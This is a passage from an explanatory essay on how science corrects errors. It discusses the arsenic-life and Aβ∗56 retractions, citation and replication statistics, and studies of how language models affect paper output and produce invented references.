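Nissen and colleagues suggest that the process may already contain a partial remedy, because negative results become more surprising as belief in a claim grows. They therefore modeled the share of negative results that get published as rising with belief, from a low baseline to 100% when everyone is certain the claim is true. In many cases this made false claims much less likely to be accepted, but it did not eliminate the problem.

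With a baseline publication rate of 5% and the error rates from the worked example, more than half of negative results are published once readers think the claim is as likely to be true as false. The share published passes the break-even point of 9.4% as soon as belief in the claim exceeds about 5%, so a false claim tends to lose support long before it nears acceptance. Below that level of belief, negative results become hard to publish again, and a false claim could remain a minor possibility for some time before anyone rejects it.

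Some evidence suggests that journals behave this way. Nissen and colleagues give an example from evolutionary ecology, the hypothesis that animals with more symmetrical bodies are more attractive to mates. The first papers all reported strong associations, and negative results became more common later. The review of 103 gene and environment studies found that 96% of results were significant for new claims, but only 27% were for attempts to replicate earlier claims.

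If readers had updated as they do in the model, those replications should have been enough. With 80% power, about 48 negative results cancel 27 positive ones, and there were 73 negative results for every 27 positive. The negative replications also had larger samples, so they deserved more weight. Ioannidis had expected famous claims about genes and disease to attract refutations, and they did, but researchers kept studying the same genes for years.

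A likely reason the claim came to be accepted is that researchers kept changing it. The model assumes a fixed claim that gains or loses support with each result. When results cast doubt on a direct link between the serotonin transporter gene and depression, researchers turned to the gene's interaction with stress, and then to particular kinds of stress or other variants in the gene. A negative result counted only against the version it had tested, so each new version began with little evidence against it, and a positive result for it counted as a discovery.

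Six of the ten muscle disease papers with original data were critical, so getting critical results published was hardly the obstacle. Putting these papers into the model is only an illustration, since nobody knows their true error rates, but it shows how much citation mattered. A reader who starts with even odds and sees only the four supportive papers ends up at 16⁴, or about 65,000, to 1 in favour. A reader who sees all ten ends up at about 6 to 1 in favour. If she also counts the two papers that probably shared their data as one, she ends up at nearly 3 to 1 against.

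Making negative results easier to publish is therefore worthwhile, especially in fields where most of them never appear, but that change alone would not have made either of these claims much easier to correct. Reviewers of the muscle disease papers could have asked whether those papers cited the contrary data. Depression researchers needed to state in advance which result would make them give up on the gene, and to use samples large enough for that result to be convincing.

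## Correcting the published record: the arsenic-bacterium and amyloid papers

Papers contradicting the beta-amyloid claim about muscle disease had been published, but someone who read only the supportive papers would not have learned of them. A journal can alert such readers by attaching a notice to the paper they are likely to find. The strongest such notice is a retraction, and journals took more than 14 years to retract one of the best-known disputed papers of this century and more than 18 years to retract another.

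### The kinds of notice

| Notice | What it means | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Other scientists criticize the paper, usually alongside a reply from its authors | The critics write it, and the editor decides whether to publish it |
| Erratum, or correction | Part of the paper is wrong, but its main conclusions stand | The authors usually propose it, and the editor accepts or refuses |
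| Expression of concern | The editor has serious doubts, often while an investigation continues | The editor |
| Retraction | Readers should no longer rely on the paper, which normally stays online with a label | The authors may ask for it, but the editor can act without their consent |

Universities investigate misconduct by their own staff and can recommend a retraction, but they can't order one. Many journals follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). As Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) explains, COPE advises editors to consider retracting a paper when they have "clear evidence that the findings are unreliable", whether the cause is misconduct or a major error. A retraction is therefore not an accusation of fraud, although many scientists treat it as one.

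### A bacterium said to live on arsenic

All known life needs phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA. In 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues, some of them at NASA, reported in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake, a very alkaline lake in California, could grow using arsenic instead of phosphorus and build it into its DNA. NASA had announced a press conference about a finding that would affect the search for extraterrestrial life, and people online speculated that the agency had discovered aliens.

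Critics attacked the paper at once. Some doubted that DNA with arsenic in its backbone would hold together, and many suspected contamination. If the arsenic compound in the growth medium contained a little phosphate, the bacteria could have lived on that. If the researchers had not purified the DNA properly, the arsenic they detected might not have been part of it. *Science* published eight critical comments and the researchers' reply.

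Two studies followed in 2012, also in *Science*. Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic* reports that Rosemary Redfield's laboratory at the University of British Columbia repeated the experiments and found no evidence that the bacterium used arsenic to survive. Microbiologists at ETH Zurich concluded that the bacterium tolerates arsenic extremely well and is very good at scavenging phosphorus. Chemistry World mentions ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, as another possible source of phosphate. Arsenic may cause cells to break down their ribosomes, and a few tolerant cells could then live on the phosphate released.

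All four links held within two years, but ordinary use of the result contributed little. Redfield's study was a dedicated replication, and people challenged the arsenic claim because it was so astonishing. Most experts already considered the matter settled when the two studies came out.

The paper itself stood for another 13 years. It had appeared online on 2 December 2010, and *Science* retracted it on 24 July 2025, according to Science Chronicle's *At long last, Science retracts controversial, hyped up paper on ‘arsenic life’* (2025). The process had started by October 2024, after a *New York Times* reporter who was writing about Wolfe-Simon contacted the journal. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief, explained in the notice that in 2012 the journal reserved retraction for data manipulation and for problems that authors themselves reported. Its standards had since expanded to let editors retract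 a paper whose experiments did not support its key conclusions. He saw no deliberate fraud in the arsenic paper. Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy* reports that *Science* had retracted ten papers for unintended errors since 2019.

Most of the authors signed a letter of objection. They stood by their data and said that disputes about how well evidence supports a conclusion are a normal part of science. One of them, Ariel Anbar of Arizona State University, told Retraction Watch that the journal had never clearly stated the error to the authors. Its first draft of the notice relied on the two studies from 2012. After the authors pointed out how those studies had departed from the original conditions, they heard nothing for months, and the next draft cited the expanded standards without specifics. The published notice doesn't mention contamination,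 which the editors gave as a reason in a blog post the same day. Anbar said that the authors first saw the post when a reporter sent it to them. NASA, which helped fund the research, did not support the retraction either, according to KQED's *A science journal pulled a controversial study about a bizarre life form*.

COPE accepts honest error as grounds for retraction, so the disagreement is over whether the paper contained an error or only an unpopular interpretation. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, thinks the evidence never supported the conclusion, because phosphate had contaminated the arsenic from the start. Anbar says the authors dealt with this argument in 2011. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when it published the paper, asked why they hadn't done the obvious experiments to answer their critics in the years since. That question is hard for the authors to answer,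 and the journal has a much stronger case on the science.

The authors have a stronger case about procedure. A retraction notice should say what went wrong. Thorp said the notice left out contamination because that was more detail than a notice usually contains, but this is a weak explanation when contamination is the whole reason for disbelieving the paper. He also said that *Science* had no plans to review its other papers that had drawn formal comments. So the journal retracted this paper partly because a newspaper asked about it, and papers with equally serious flaws may remain unretracted because nobody has asked about them. Almost a year later, Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026) still called the decision a controversial precedent.

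### The amyloid assembly Aβ∗56

By the early 2000s many Alzheimer's researchers suspected that the plaques of amyloid-beta in patients' brains did less damage than smaller, soluble clusters of the protein, called oligomers. But nobody had proved that any particular oligomer harmed memory. On 16 March 2006 Sylvain Lesné and Karen Ashe of the University of Minnesota, with six colleagues, reported in *Nature* that they had found one that did. They isolated it from the brains of mice that make the human protein, named it Aβ∗56 after its molecular weight, and injected it into young rats. The rats became much worse at remembering where a platform was hidden in a maze.

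*Blots on a field?* (Piller, 2022), a six-month investigation for the news section of *Science*, found that about 2,300 scholarly articles had cited the paper. Only four other basic Alzheimer's research reports published since 2006 had been cited more often. Yet hardly anyone outside Minnesota reported detecting Aβ∗56.

Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation* reports that many researchers, some speaking off the record, had tried and failed to replicate the work. Most had not published their attempts. The charity Cure Alzheimer's Fund (2022) says that it paid for one attempt, which failed, and then funded no further work on Aβ∗56. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard did publish, reporting in two 2008 papers that he couldn't find the assembly in human tissue or fluid. But the experiments in the *Nature* paper had used mice and rats, so his result did not directly contradict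 them, and he went on to cite the paper, at least 13 times in all.

Laboratories that failed to find Aβ∗56 could blame the instability of oligomers, which turn into one another even during purification. Donna Wilcock, an Alzheimer's researcher at the University of Kentucky, doubted for this reason that anyone had ever had pure Aβ∗56. Ashe told Alzforum that the same instability can make the assembly "frustratingly elusive". Both interpretations are reasonable, so a failed attempt settled very little, and the third link failed much as it had for Schön's transistors.

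Like Schön's work, the paper was discredited because of its figures, several of which were western blots. To make a western blot, a scientist draws a protein mixture through a gel, which separates the proteins by size, and then uses antibodies to make each protein visible as a dark band. The bands look like smudges, and no two real ones are quite alike, but Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, noticed some that looked the same. He matched the contrast of two sets of bands, coloured each set differently and laid one over the other. The correlation between them was 0.98, where 1 would mean identical images, and separate bands should correlate far less. Two independent image analysts, Elisabeth Bik and Jana Christopher, broadly agreed with him, though they warned that image processing can produce some suspicious marks by accident. Schrag and Bik eventually flagged more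 than 20 of Lesné's papers, ten of them about Aβ∗56.

*Nature* added a note on 14 July 2022 advising readers to use the results with caution, and retracted the paper on 24 June 2024. *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites "excessive manipulation, including splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool" and adds that the data cannot be verified from the surviving records. Six of the eight authors agreed to the retraction, one did not answer the editors, and Lesné disagreed. *University of Minnesota retracts pioneering studies in stem cells, Alzheimer's disease* (Olson, 2024) reports that Ashe had wanted to publish a correction instead and agreed to retract only when the editors refused. The university's review found no research misconduct related to this paper. Lesné resigned effective 1 March 2025. By then, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of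 Minnesota Alzheimer’s researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025), the university had raised concerns with journals about four more of his publications.

The protein Aβ∗56 may exist even though an image was doctored. Ashe says her laboratory regularly detects it in some mice, and Liu, Lapcinski and Ashe (2025), in *Amyloid‐ß oligomer Aß∗56 is associated with Alzheimer’s dementia independently of amyloid pathology*, report a link with dementia from a study of human brain tissue. Still, there is little reason to believe the claim until laboratories with no stake in it confirm it. By contrast, critics of the arsenic paper are nearly certain that its conclusion is false, but they accept that the researchers were honest. Both papers are labelled as retracted, so a reader has to open the notice to find out whether the problem was misconduct or error, and the arsenic paper's notice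 doesn't make this very clear.

### From noticing an error to warning readers

Someone has to notice the error first, and in the amyloid case this happened largely by luck. A lawyer had paid Schrag $18,000 to examine separate research on an Alzheimer's drug. The lawyer's clients were two neuroscientists who would profit if the drugmaker's share price fell. In December 2021, hoping to sharpen his technique, Schrag looked for examples on PubPeer, a website where scientists point out possible errors in papers, and found complaints about papers by Lesné, whom he had never heard of. Software, including AI tools that look for errors, can greatly reduce the work of this kind of search, but it doesn't speed up the later stages of correction.

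The critic then needs evidence, and the authors usually hold the best of it. Schrag called his findings red flags because proof would require the original images. If the authors can't produce them, the journal may retract the paper. On 17 June 2024, *Nature* retracted a 2002 paper from Minnesota because Catherine Verfaillie's team could not find the correct version of a disputed photograph. The paper had reported that stem cells from adult bone marrow could grow into many other types of tissue. But missing data can also prevent a retraction. Thorp says that *Science* needs a detailed technical challenge and data it can examine even if the authors won't cooperate, so a critic who has neither will probably fail.

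Next, an editor has to be willing to act. Treves, Chinn and Krofel (2026), in *Irreproducible research and a typology of replication efforts*, describe a 1999 paper reporting that shooting coyotes from aircraft in winter protects sheep. Two teams reanalysed it, in 2004 and 2016, and objected, among other things, that the comparison pastures were badly chosen. Then the 1999 paper's lead author described the methods in a sworn statement for a federal court case, and parts of his description contradicted the paper. Fourteen scholars wrote to the journal in July 2018. The editor and the publisher, The Wildlife Society, replied that a retraction wasn't warranted and that the critics should submit a comment for peer review.

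That is a normal answer, and the critics might have done better to accept it. They declined because they had no new data and thought peer reviewers were not qualified to weigh court testimony against a published method. The journal has attached no notice, and the US government agency whose use of the paper was disputed in the lawsuit still cites it.

An editor who does act may wait a long time for a university to investigate. Schrag took his concerns to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in January 2022, almost two and a half years before the retraction. The stem-cell paper took far longer to retract. A journalist raised doubts in 2006, the authors corrected an image in 2007, Bik found more duplicated images in 2019, and the retraction came five years later. Retracting one paper also doesn't remove copies of its images from others. Piller reported in 2022 that a picture of purified Aβ∗56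 had reappeared in a later paper by Lesné and Ashe. *Retraction notice* (2026) withdrew a paper from *Neurobiology of Aging* because it reused an image from the *Nature* article, probably that one. If so, the journal took four years to act on a duplication that *Science* had already reported.

The parties may also argue about the wording, as they did for months over the arsenic paper. Even when authors accept that they were wrong, readers may not find out. In 2006 Boris Worm and colleagues predicted in *Science* that overfishing would almost completely deplete many important fish stocks within 48 years. At least ten rebuttals followed, and in 2009 Worm and many of his critics published a new paper together, in which they expected stocks to recover in five of ten well-studied ecosystems. In 2010 *The Sunday Times* still ran a headline about fish stocks being "eaten to extinction by 2050".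 Treves and colleagues take the case from an earlier study by Banobi and others, who found that 97% of the papers citing the original did so uncritically and without mentioning a rebuttal. Across seven disputed fisheries papers, the rebuttals received less than 6% as many citations as the papers they rebutted.

Other writers have used the term *zombie* for a retracted paper that people still cite with approval. Treves and colleagues add the *vampire*, a paper that has failed replication or can't be replicated and carries no notice, but that people still cite with approval. Many papers on misidentified cell lines are in much the same position. Treves and colleagues would like bold notices on the first page of vampire papers, with a high threshold so that scientists can't use the label against rivals. They suggest that one failed reanalysis of the same data is often sufficient, while repetitions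 with new data should fail at least twice, since the animals, the site or the people may have differed.

### How many papers journals retract

*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports more than 55,000 retractions in the Retraction Watch Database, over 10,000 of them from 2023. Journals retracted about 11 of every 10,000 papers between 2000 and 2024. From 2000 to 2022, the number of retracted papers grew by 22% a year and the number of publications by about 6%, so retractions per paper rose roughly twentyfold. This could mean that more papers are bad or that journals have become stricter, as *Science* has with its new standard.

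The retraction rate is still tiny compared with the likely share of papers that are seriously flawed. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* cites a survey of 125 corresponding authors from a major medical journal, five of whom (4%) had discovered fraudulent data in their own article. The sample is small, so the true share might be as low as 1.3%, but even that is over ten times the average retraction rate. The fruit-fly project suggests a similar gap for errors of all kinds. At 11 retractions per 10,000 papers, we would expect less than one among its 400 articles, yet at least 43 contained a claim that later evidence contradicted. Most of those 43 probably didn't deserve a retraction, at least under the older standards, but some sort of warning would have helped readers.

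Even the papers that journals eventually retract can stay in circulation for a very long time.

| Paper | Published | Early public doubts | Retracted | Time in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic bacterium | December 2010 | December 2010 | July 2025 | 14 years 7 months |
| Aβ∗56 | March 2006 | 2008 (not found in human samples), 2022 (images) | June 2024 | 18 years 3 months |
| Adult stem cells | 2002 | 2006 | June 2024 | About 22 years |

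These cases are notorious, so they can't show the typical delay. An average over all retractions would also be biased, because it would leave out every flawed paper that hasn't been retracted yet.

Paper mills, which fabricate research articles in bulk, have made the backlog worse. Christopher, then at the publisher FEBS Press, raised the alarm in 2018 after seeing manuscripts from apparently unconnected authors in which supposedly different western blots had the same background. According to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*, Bik and others had listed more than 1,300 suspected paper-mill articles by March 2021, and journals had retracted 370 of them, or about 28%. Some of the rest may be genuine, but the mills can produce articles much faster than an editor can investigate them. At 22% growth a year, retractions double about every three and a half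 years. If the mills' output doubles faster than that, journals will retract a shrinking share of it.

### What readers do after a correction

Scientists seem to stop citing retracted work quickly, Clancy concludes in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, a review of the evidence. One study he describes looked at papers that had nothing against them except that they covered similar topics to a retracted paper. These papers also lost citations, compared with papers published just before and after them in the same journal. They lost most when the retraction cast doubt on the findings, rather than when it was for a problem such as publishing data without permission. This is good news for correction, though some of the similar papers may have been sound.

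A failed replication has much less effect. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) followed 98 articles published in selective psychology journals in 2008, which other researchers tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced later citations by only 5% to 9%, which was not significantly different from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original study also cited the replication.

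The 14% decline that Clark and colleagues found does not necessarily conflict with this, because the decline grew over time and von Hippel could follow his articles for only a few years after the replications.

Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reached a gloomier conclusion in 2021, using three large replication projects that covered leading psychology journals, leading economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. *Pandora's Box* reports that studies that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and that publishing the replications did not change the difference. Surprising claims probably attract more citations and are also more likely to be false, which would explain the difference but not why readers ignored the replications.

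A likely reason for the contrast is that a retraction is marked on the paper itself, where anyone who looks it up will see it, while a failed replication is a separate article that readers have to know about. But retractions also tend to involve worse problems, often misconduct, and readers may care more about those. To separate the two explanations, journals could add links to failed replications on a random half of the affected papers and later compare citations between the two halves.

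### Whether the experts had already changed their minds

Alzheimer's researchers replied that the field had never depended on Aβ∗56. Selkoe and Cummings, in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, complained that Piller's article exaggerated the paper's influence. Mathias Jucker of the University of Tübingen told Alzforum that he didn't think the field would have developed differently without the paper. Colin Masters of the University of Melbourne called the affair a good example of science correcting itself.

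If 2,300 articles cited the paper and only a handful of groups ever reported seeing Aβ∗56, most of those articles can't have depended on the finding. The Cure Alzheimer's Fund says people cited it as general support for the idea that oligomers are harmful, for which there was plenty of other evidence. Experts can also doubt a finding before anyone has refuted it in print. In the replication projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used, specialists predicted quite well which studies would fail to replicate. Citation counts therefore overstate how much specialists believe a finding, and the small declines in citations after failed replications may partly reflect doubts that specialists already had.

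But almost all the testimony about Aβ∗56 comes from after July 2022, when researchers would not have wanted to admit they had been fooled. Other experts remembered the paper's influence differently. Wilcock told Piller that it led many investigators to look for heavier oligomers, and the Nobel laureate Thomas Südhof said that people were starting their own experiments from its results. The NIH awarded Lesné a new grant of up to five years in May 2022, four months after Schrag had reported his concerns to the agency. The correction also began with a lawyer, two short sellers and a chance search on PubPeer, so it is a poor example of researchers catching errors by building on one another's work.

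Experts' doubts also did not stop an agency from relying on the coyote paper or a newspaper from announcing the end of fish. The experts on arsenic had changed their minds publicly, in the journal that published the paper, so a careful reader could learn what was wrong with it long before the retraction. Most of the failures to reproduce the Aβ∗56 findings were private, and the paper carried no warning until *Nature* added a note in July 2022.

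## Papers that nobody reads or uses

The arsenic and Aβ∗56 papers were famous, so many people had reason to look at them closely. Most papers get far less attention. If nobody uses a finding, the first of the four links is missing, so the other three can't follow.

### How many papers go uncited

Many people believe that most papers are never cited. Plantae's *Plant Cell papers get cited* quotes one version of the claim, which puts the share at "some 90%". A less extreme count in Science (1991) found that 36.7% of physics papers and 38.8% of chemistry papers published in 1984 had no citations by the end of 1988. Those two fields had the lowest uncited rates.

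The belief was roughly right a century ago, but it's now wrong for every broad area except the humanities. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) tracked more than 27 million papers, excluding citations by a paper's own first author. At the start of the twentieth century, 10% to 20% of papers were cited within about two years. By 2005 the share was 80% in medicine and 60% in the natural sciences and engineering. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) gives figures for a longer window. The table combines these with a Times Higher Education analysis of a different database.

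| Papers | Published | Years allowed | Still uncited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2002 | 5 | 12% | Larivière and colleagues |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 2002 | 5 | 27% | Larivière and colleagues |
| Social sciences | 2002 | 5 | 32% | Larivière and colleagues |
| Literature and literary theory | 2012 | 5 | 75% | Times Higher Education |
| Visual and performing arts | 2012 | 5 | 77% | Times Higher Education |
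| All fields | 1980 | 10 | 34% | Kozlowski and colleagues |
| All fields | 2010 | 10 | 11% | Kozlowski and colleagues |

The humanities figures are high partly because scholars there tend to cite books instead of articles. At the other extreme, only five of about 5,700 papers in the journal *The Plant Cell* had no citations by May 2017. All these figures come from databases that include only selected journals, and papers in other journals are probably cited less.

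The related claim that nobody reads most papers is harder to test. A download shows only that someone opened a file, and a paper can have many readers who never write papers. Bayer's and Amgen's scientists read academic papers closely and usually published nothing about them. Some uncited papers have therefore had serious users, but there is no good way to count them.

The fall in uncited papers does not show that scientists now use one another's work more closely, because longer reference lists would leave fewer papers uncited even if nobody read more than before. *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions* (2008) found that the share of uncited papers depends mainly on how many references there are for each paper published. If references were distributed among papers at random, an average of one per paper would leave 37% uncited, two would leave 14%, and three would leave 5%. Bekkerman,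 Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million papers and found that the average number of references rose between 2015 and 2025 in all five disciplines they covered.

### Citing without reading

Some authors copy references from other papers without looking at the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, estimated how many by studying misprints. They found misprints, such as a wrong page number, in 196 of the 4,300 citations to a physics paper. Only 45 of the misprints were different, and one appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, so authors must have copied most of the 196 misprints from other papers.

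If the 45 people who first made each misprint had consulted the original and the other 151 had not, the share of readers would be 45/196, or 23%. But some of the 45 were probably copying too, and made a new mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper, then either consults the original or copies the reference, and occasionally introduces a misprint either way. Depending on the details, the share of readers in the model is 17% to 22%, so they settled on about 20%. They counted anyone who had checked the reference in a reliable database as a reader, which tends to raise the estimate.

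It may be too harsh in another respect. A physicist could have read this paper as a student and copied the reference years later to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that someone who had the original to hand would have had little reason to copy, but this doesn't cover people who had read it long before. In *Theory of citing* (2011), they compare their result with two older ones. Broadus looked at 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had got wrong, and found that 23% appeared to have copied the reference from the book. That is closer to a minimum, because this method can't detect anyone who copied a correct version. Hoerman and Nowicke got 86%, but from only seven papers. We can safely conclude that copying is common, but any estimate of how common is much less certain.

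Even authors who have read a paper may not depend on it, and most of those who cited the Aβ∗56 paper probably didn't.

### How many of one year's papers get a real test

Citation counts give a rough idea of how many papers are used closely enough for an error to show. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) reports counts, collected in 2018, for 1,665 psychology articles from 2014. Nearly 40% had five citations or fewer within three years, and only 1.3% had more than 50.

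Suppose all these articles were false. Under the formula from the ammonia case, a false finding needs about one use to be exposed if its failure is obvious, and 35 if each use has only a 2% chance of exposing it. The table estimates how many of every 1,000 articles would get enough uses, based on the curve that Lewandowsky and Oberauer fitted to the citation counts.

| Uses needed | If every citation is a use | If one citation in five is a use |
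|---|---|---|
| 1 (failure is obvious) | About 890 | About 570 |
| 35 (2% chance per use) | About 37 | Fewer than 1 |

The 2% figure is invented, and three years is a short time. Laboratories that tried to use a finding, failed and gave up are also missing, because they published nothing that cited it. Still, no reasonable correction would close the gap between the rows. Ordinary use can check most of a year's papers if errors are easy to see, but only the few that become famous if errors are hard to see. This fits the fruit-fly project, where later work had left 28% of the claims untested.

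Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 90 million papers for a 2021 article. According to an immunologist's account in *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, they found that when a field publishes more, new papers are less likely to become widely known and established ideas become harder to challenge. This would apply to corrections too, since a paper that contradicts a famous one is also a new paper that people have to notice.

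Kozlowski and colleagues found that citations have become more evenly spread since 1980, mainly because fewer papers go uncited. The top 1% of papers kept about a tenth of all citations throughout. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but they can both be true if far more papers now get a citation or two while close attention remains limited to a few. Getting one citation rather than none hardly makes a false finding more likely to be exposed.

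### What language models have changed

Language models make it easier to write papers, which could leave fewer readers for each one. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They compared the words in each abstract with those typical of human and machine-written abstracts, and dated each author's adoption of a language model to the first paper that looked machine-assisted. After adoption, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences). The researchers said they had not shown that the models caused the increase.

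Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption from an author's first flagged paper can make output appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose the detector flags 15% of papers completely at random. An author is most likely to get a first flag in a month with many papers, and the month before it by definition has no flagged papers. Under simple assumptions, output in that earlier month averages 15% below normal, so a return to normal looks like a rise of about 18%.

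They then tested this on real arXiv data. When they repeated the original analysis, they found a rise of about 43%. The rise was about 45% when they dated "adoption" from the first abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", and about 35% when they used random flags. They still found a rise of about 12% when they ran the real detector on data from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

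Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), the original team, accepted in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the problem was real but argued that it was too small to explain the whole result. The random flags had mostly fired more often than the detector, which exaggerated the false rise. With the rates matched, the detector's result was still 13% to 20% higher. A comparison of the same authors in early 2022 and early 2024 gave 17% to 25%, but it had no control group, so part of that could be general growth. Their most cautious comparison gave about 7%, which they call a lower bound on the association. The increase caused by the models could be smaller, since people may start using one because they already have several papers to write. A modest increase seems likely, and the original 36% is probably too high. These estimates all concern models available before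 mid-2024, and later ones can do much more of the work.

The extra papers are also harder to judge at a glance, because readers can no longer use complex prose as a quick, rough guide to which ones deserve a close look. Among papers written without a language model, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or conference, but among papers written with a model's help, they were less likely.

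### References to papers that don't exist

Some citations now refer to papers that nobody can have read, because a language model made them up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for these citations among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the three preprint collections and PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical journal articles.

They first searched for each reference's title in two large publication databases, which matched 95.1% of references. A language model then picked out items that weren't academic papers, such as websites, and corrected titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference that failed every step could still be genuine, for example if it came from an obscure journal, so they estimated how many references were invented overall rather than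 judging each one. The share of references that failed to match was fairly steady before late 2022, and they counted only the excess over that rate as invented.

By August 2025 the excess of unmatched references was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That is roughly 12,700 invented references a month. If the trend continued to December, the total for 2025 would be 146,932. These estimates assume that ordinary matching failures stayed as common as they were before 2023, which nobody can check directly. But papers whose abstracts looked machine-assisted had more unmatched references than others, as would be expected if language models were responsible.

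In a smaller audit, *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) checked 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about AI and reported that 17% could not be traced. By his breakdown, almost four-fifths of those were real papers whose details the software had garbled. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, matched nothing. He had no earlier papers to compare them with, so the audit can't show whether such references have become more common.

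Invented references do little direct damage at the rate found in PubMed Central, one in 370, but they suggest that some authors cite papers they haven't read. Earlier experiments, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found that between 20% and 91% of the references language models suggested were invented. Even at 20%, there would be four real references chosen in the same way for each invented one, and an author who didn't notice the fake probably didn't read the real ones either. Reviewers and editors seldom notice invented references. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

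It's less clear whether language models spread attention more widely. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted them cited slightly newer and less-cited work. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references tended to cite more prominent authors, even in their genuine references. These findings may not conflict, because they describe different groups of papers and a prominent author can have new papers that few people have cited yet. Kusumegi and colleagues' finding relies on the disputed method of dating adoption.

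### The case for leaving unused errors alone

Perhaps a false finding that nobody uses doesn't need to be checked, since it wastes nobody's time and checking it would. Lewandowsky and Oberauer make this argument with a simulation of 100 possible effects in psychology, of which about nine are real. Researchers run 100 experiments, each with an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. On average this gives 0.8 × 9 + 0.05 × 91 = 11.75 positive results.

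Under one policy, researchers repeat every positive result themselves and publish only those that succeed twice. Under the other, they publish all positive results immediately, and other scientists repeat the ones that interest them, roughly the top tenth by citations. In simulations, both policies lead to about the same number of real and interesting discoveries, but the first needs about ten more experiments, which is around 10% of the total effort. The gap grows to nearly 40% when a good theory guides the search, because there are more positive results to repeat. It reaches 50% or more if researchers must also repeat convincing negative results. The second policy still takes less effort when researchers manipulate their analyses or commit fraud.

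Lewandowsky and Oberauer make a strong argument against replicating every finding before publication. They may even understate the benefits of replicating only the findings that attract interest. If false findings tend to be cited more, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's results suggest, checking the most cited ones would catch a disproportionate share of errors. But their argument gives less support to relying on use alone, because it assumes that scientists deliberately replicate interesting findings and publish the results, which psychologists have seldom done.

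The simulation also can't show that the remaining errors are harmless. Of the 11.75 positive results, 4.55 are false. If scientists repeat only a tenth of them, about four false findings stay in print unchecked. Lewandowsky and Oberauer count only the experiments and the interesting discoveries, which leaves out any harm these four do. They recognize the danger that journalists and other researchers will believe unchecked results, and they propose publishing new findings provisionally, with a ban of perhaps a year on citing them or covering them in the media. A finding that failed replication would be publicly withdrawn, and one that nobody tried to replicate would carry a note saying so. Journals don't generally do this, so an unchecked finding looks the same as a solid one.

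### How an unused paper can still do harm

A paper that nobody has built on can still enter a meta-analysis. Someone pooling studies of a treatment tries to include every relevant one and weights each by size, however few citations it has. Suppose five trials with 50 people in each group find no effect, while an obscure trial with 400 in each group wrongly reports a benefit of 0.5 standard deviations. The pooled benefit is then 0.31 standard deviations, more than five standard errors from zero. A careful analyst would notice that one trial disagrees with the other five, but might reasonably trust it most because it's the largest. Doctors may then rely on the pooled result, even though nobody has used the trial for anything else. Averaging in a wrong number doesn't make anything fail, so the error stays hidden. This is a serious exception to the argument, at least in medicine, where people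 act on such averages.

A false finding, especially a negative one, can also stop others from doing the work. Suppose a treatment has a 30% chance of working, and a study with an even chance of detecting the benefit finds nothing. The chance that the treatment works is still about 18%, but a researcher choosing between projects will probably pick another. The Cure Alzheimer's Fund was sensible to drop Aβ∗56 after one failed attempt, but if that attempt was flawed, the charity would not have found out. A false positive can have the same effect if a researcher sees that someone has already published an answer to her question and expects journals to reject a repetition. Her decision leaves no citation, so a count of unused papers would include the one that put her off. Such decisions also leave very little evidence of how often they happen, and Lewandowsky and Oberauer's simulation doesn't include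 them.

Finally, AI search tools seem to make obscure papers less likely to stay obscure, which weakens the argument that errors in such papers are harmless. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers to study what happened after Microsoft added a language model to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Compared with people arriving from Google, Bing users began opening newer papers with fewer citations. This helps sound papers that had been neglected, but it also brings readers to papers that are wrong. Language models are also often trained on open-access papers, including ones that hardly anybody has cited.

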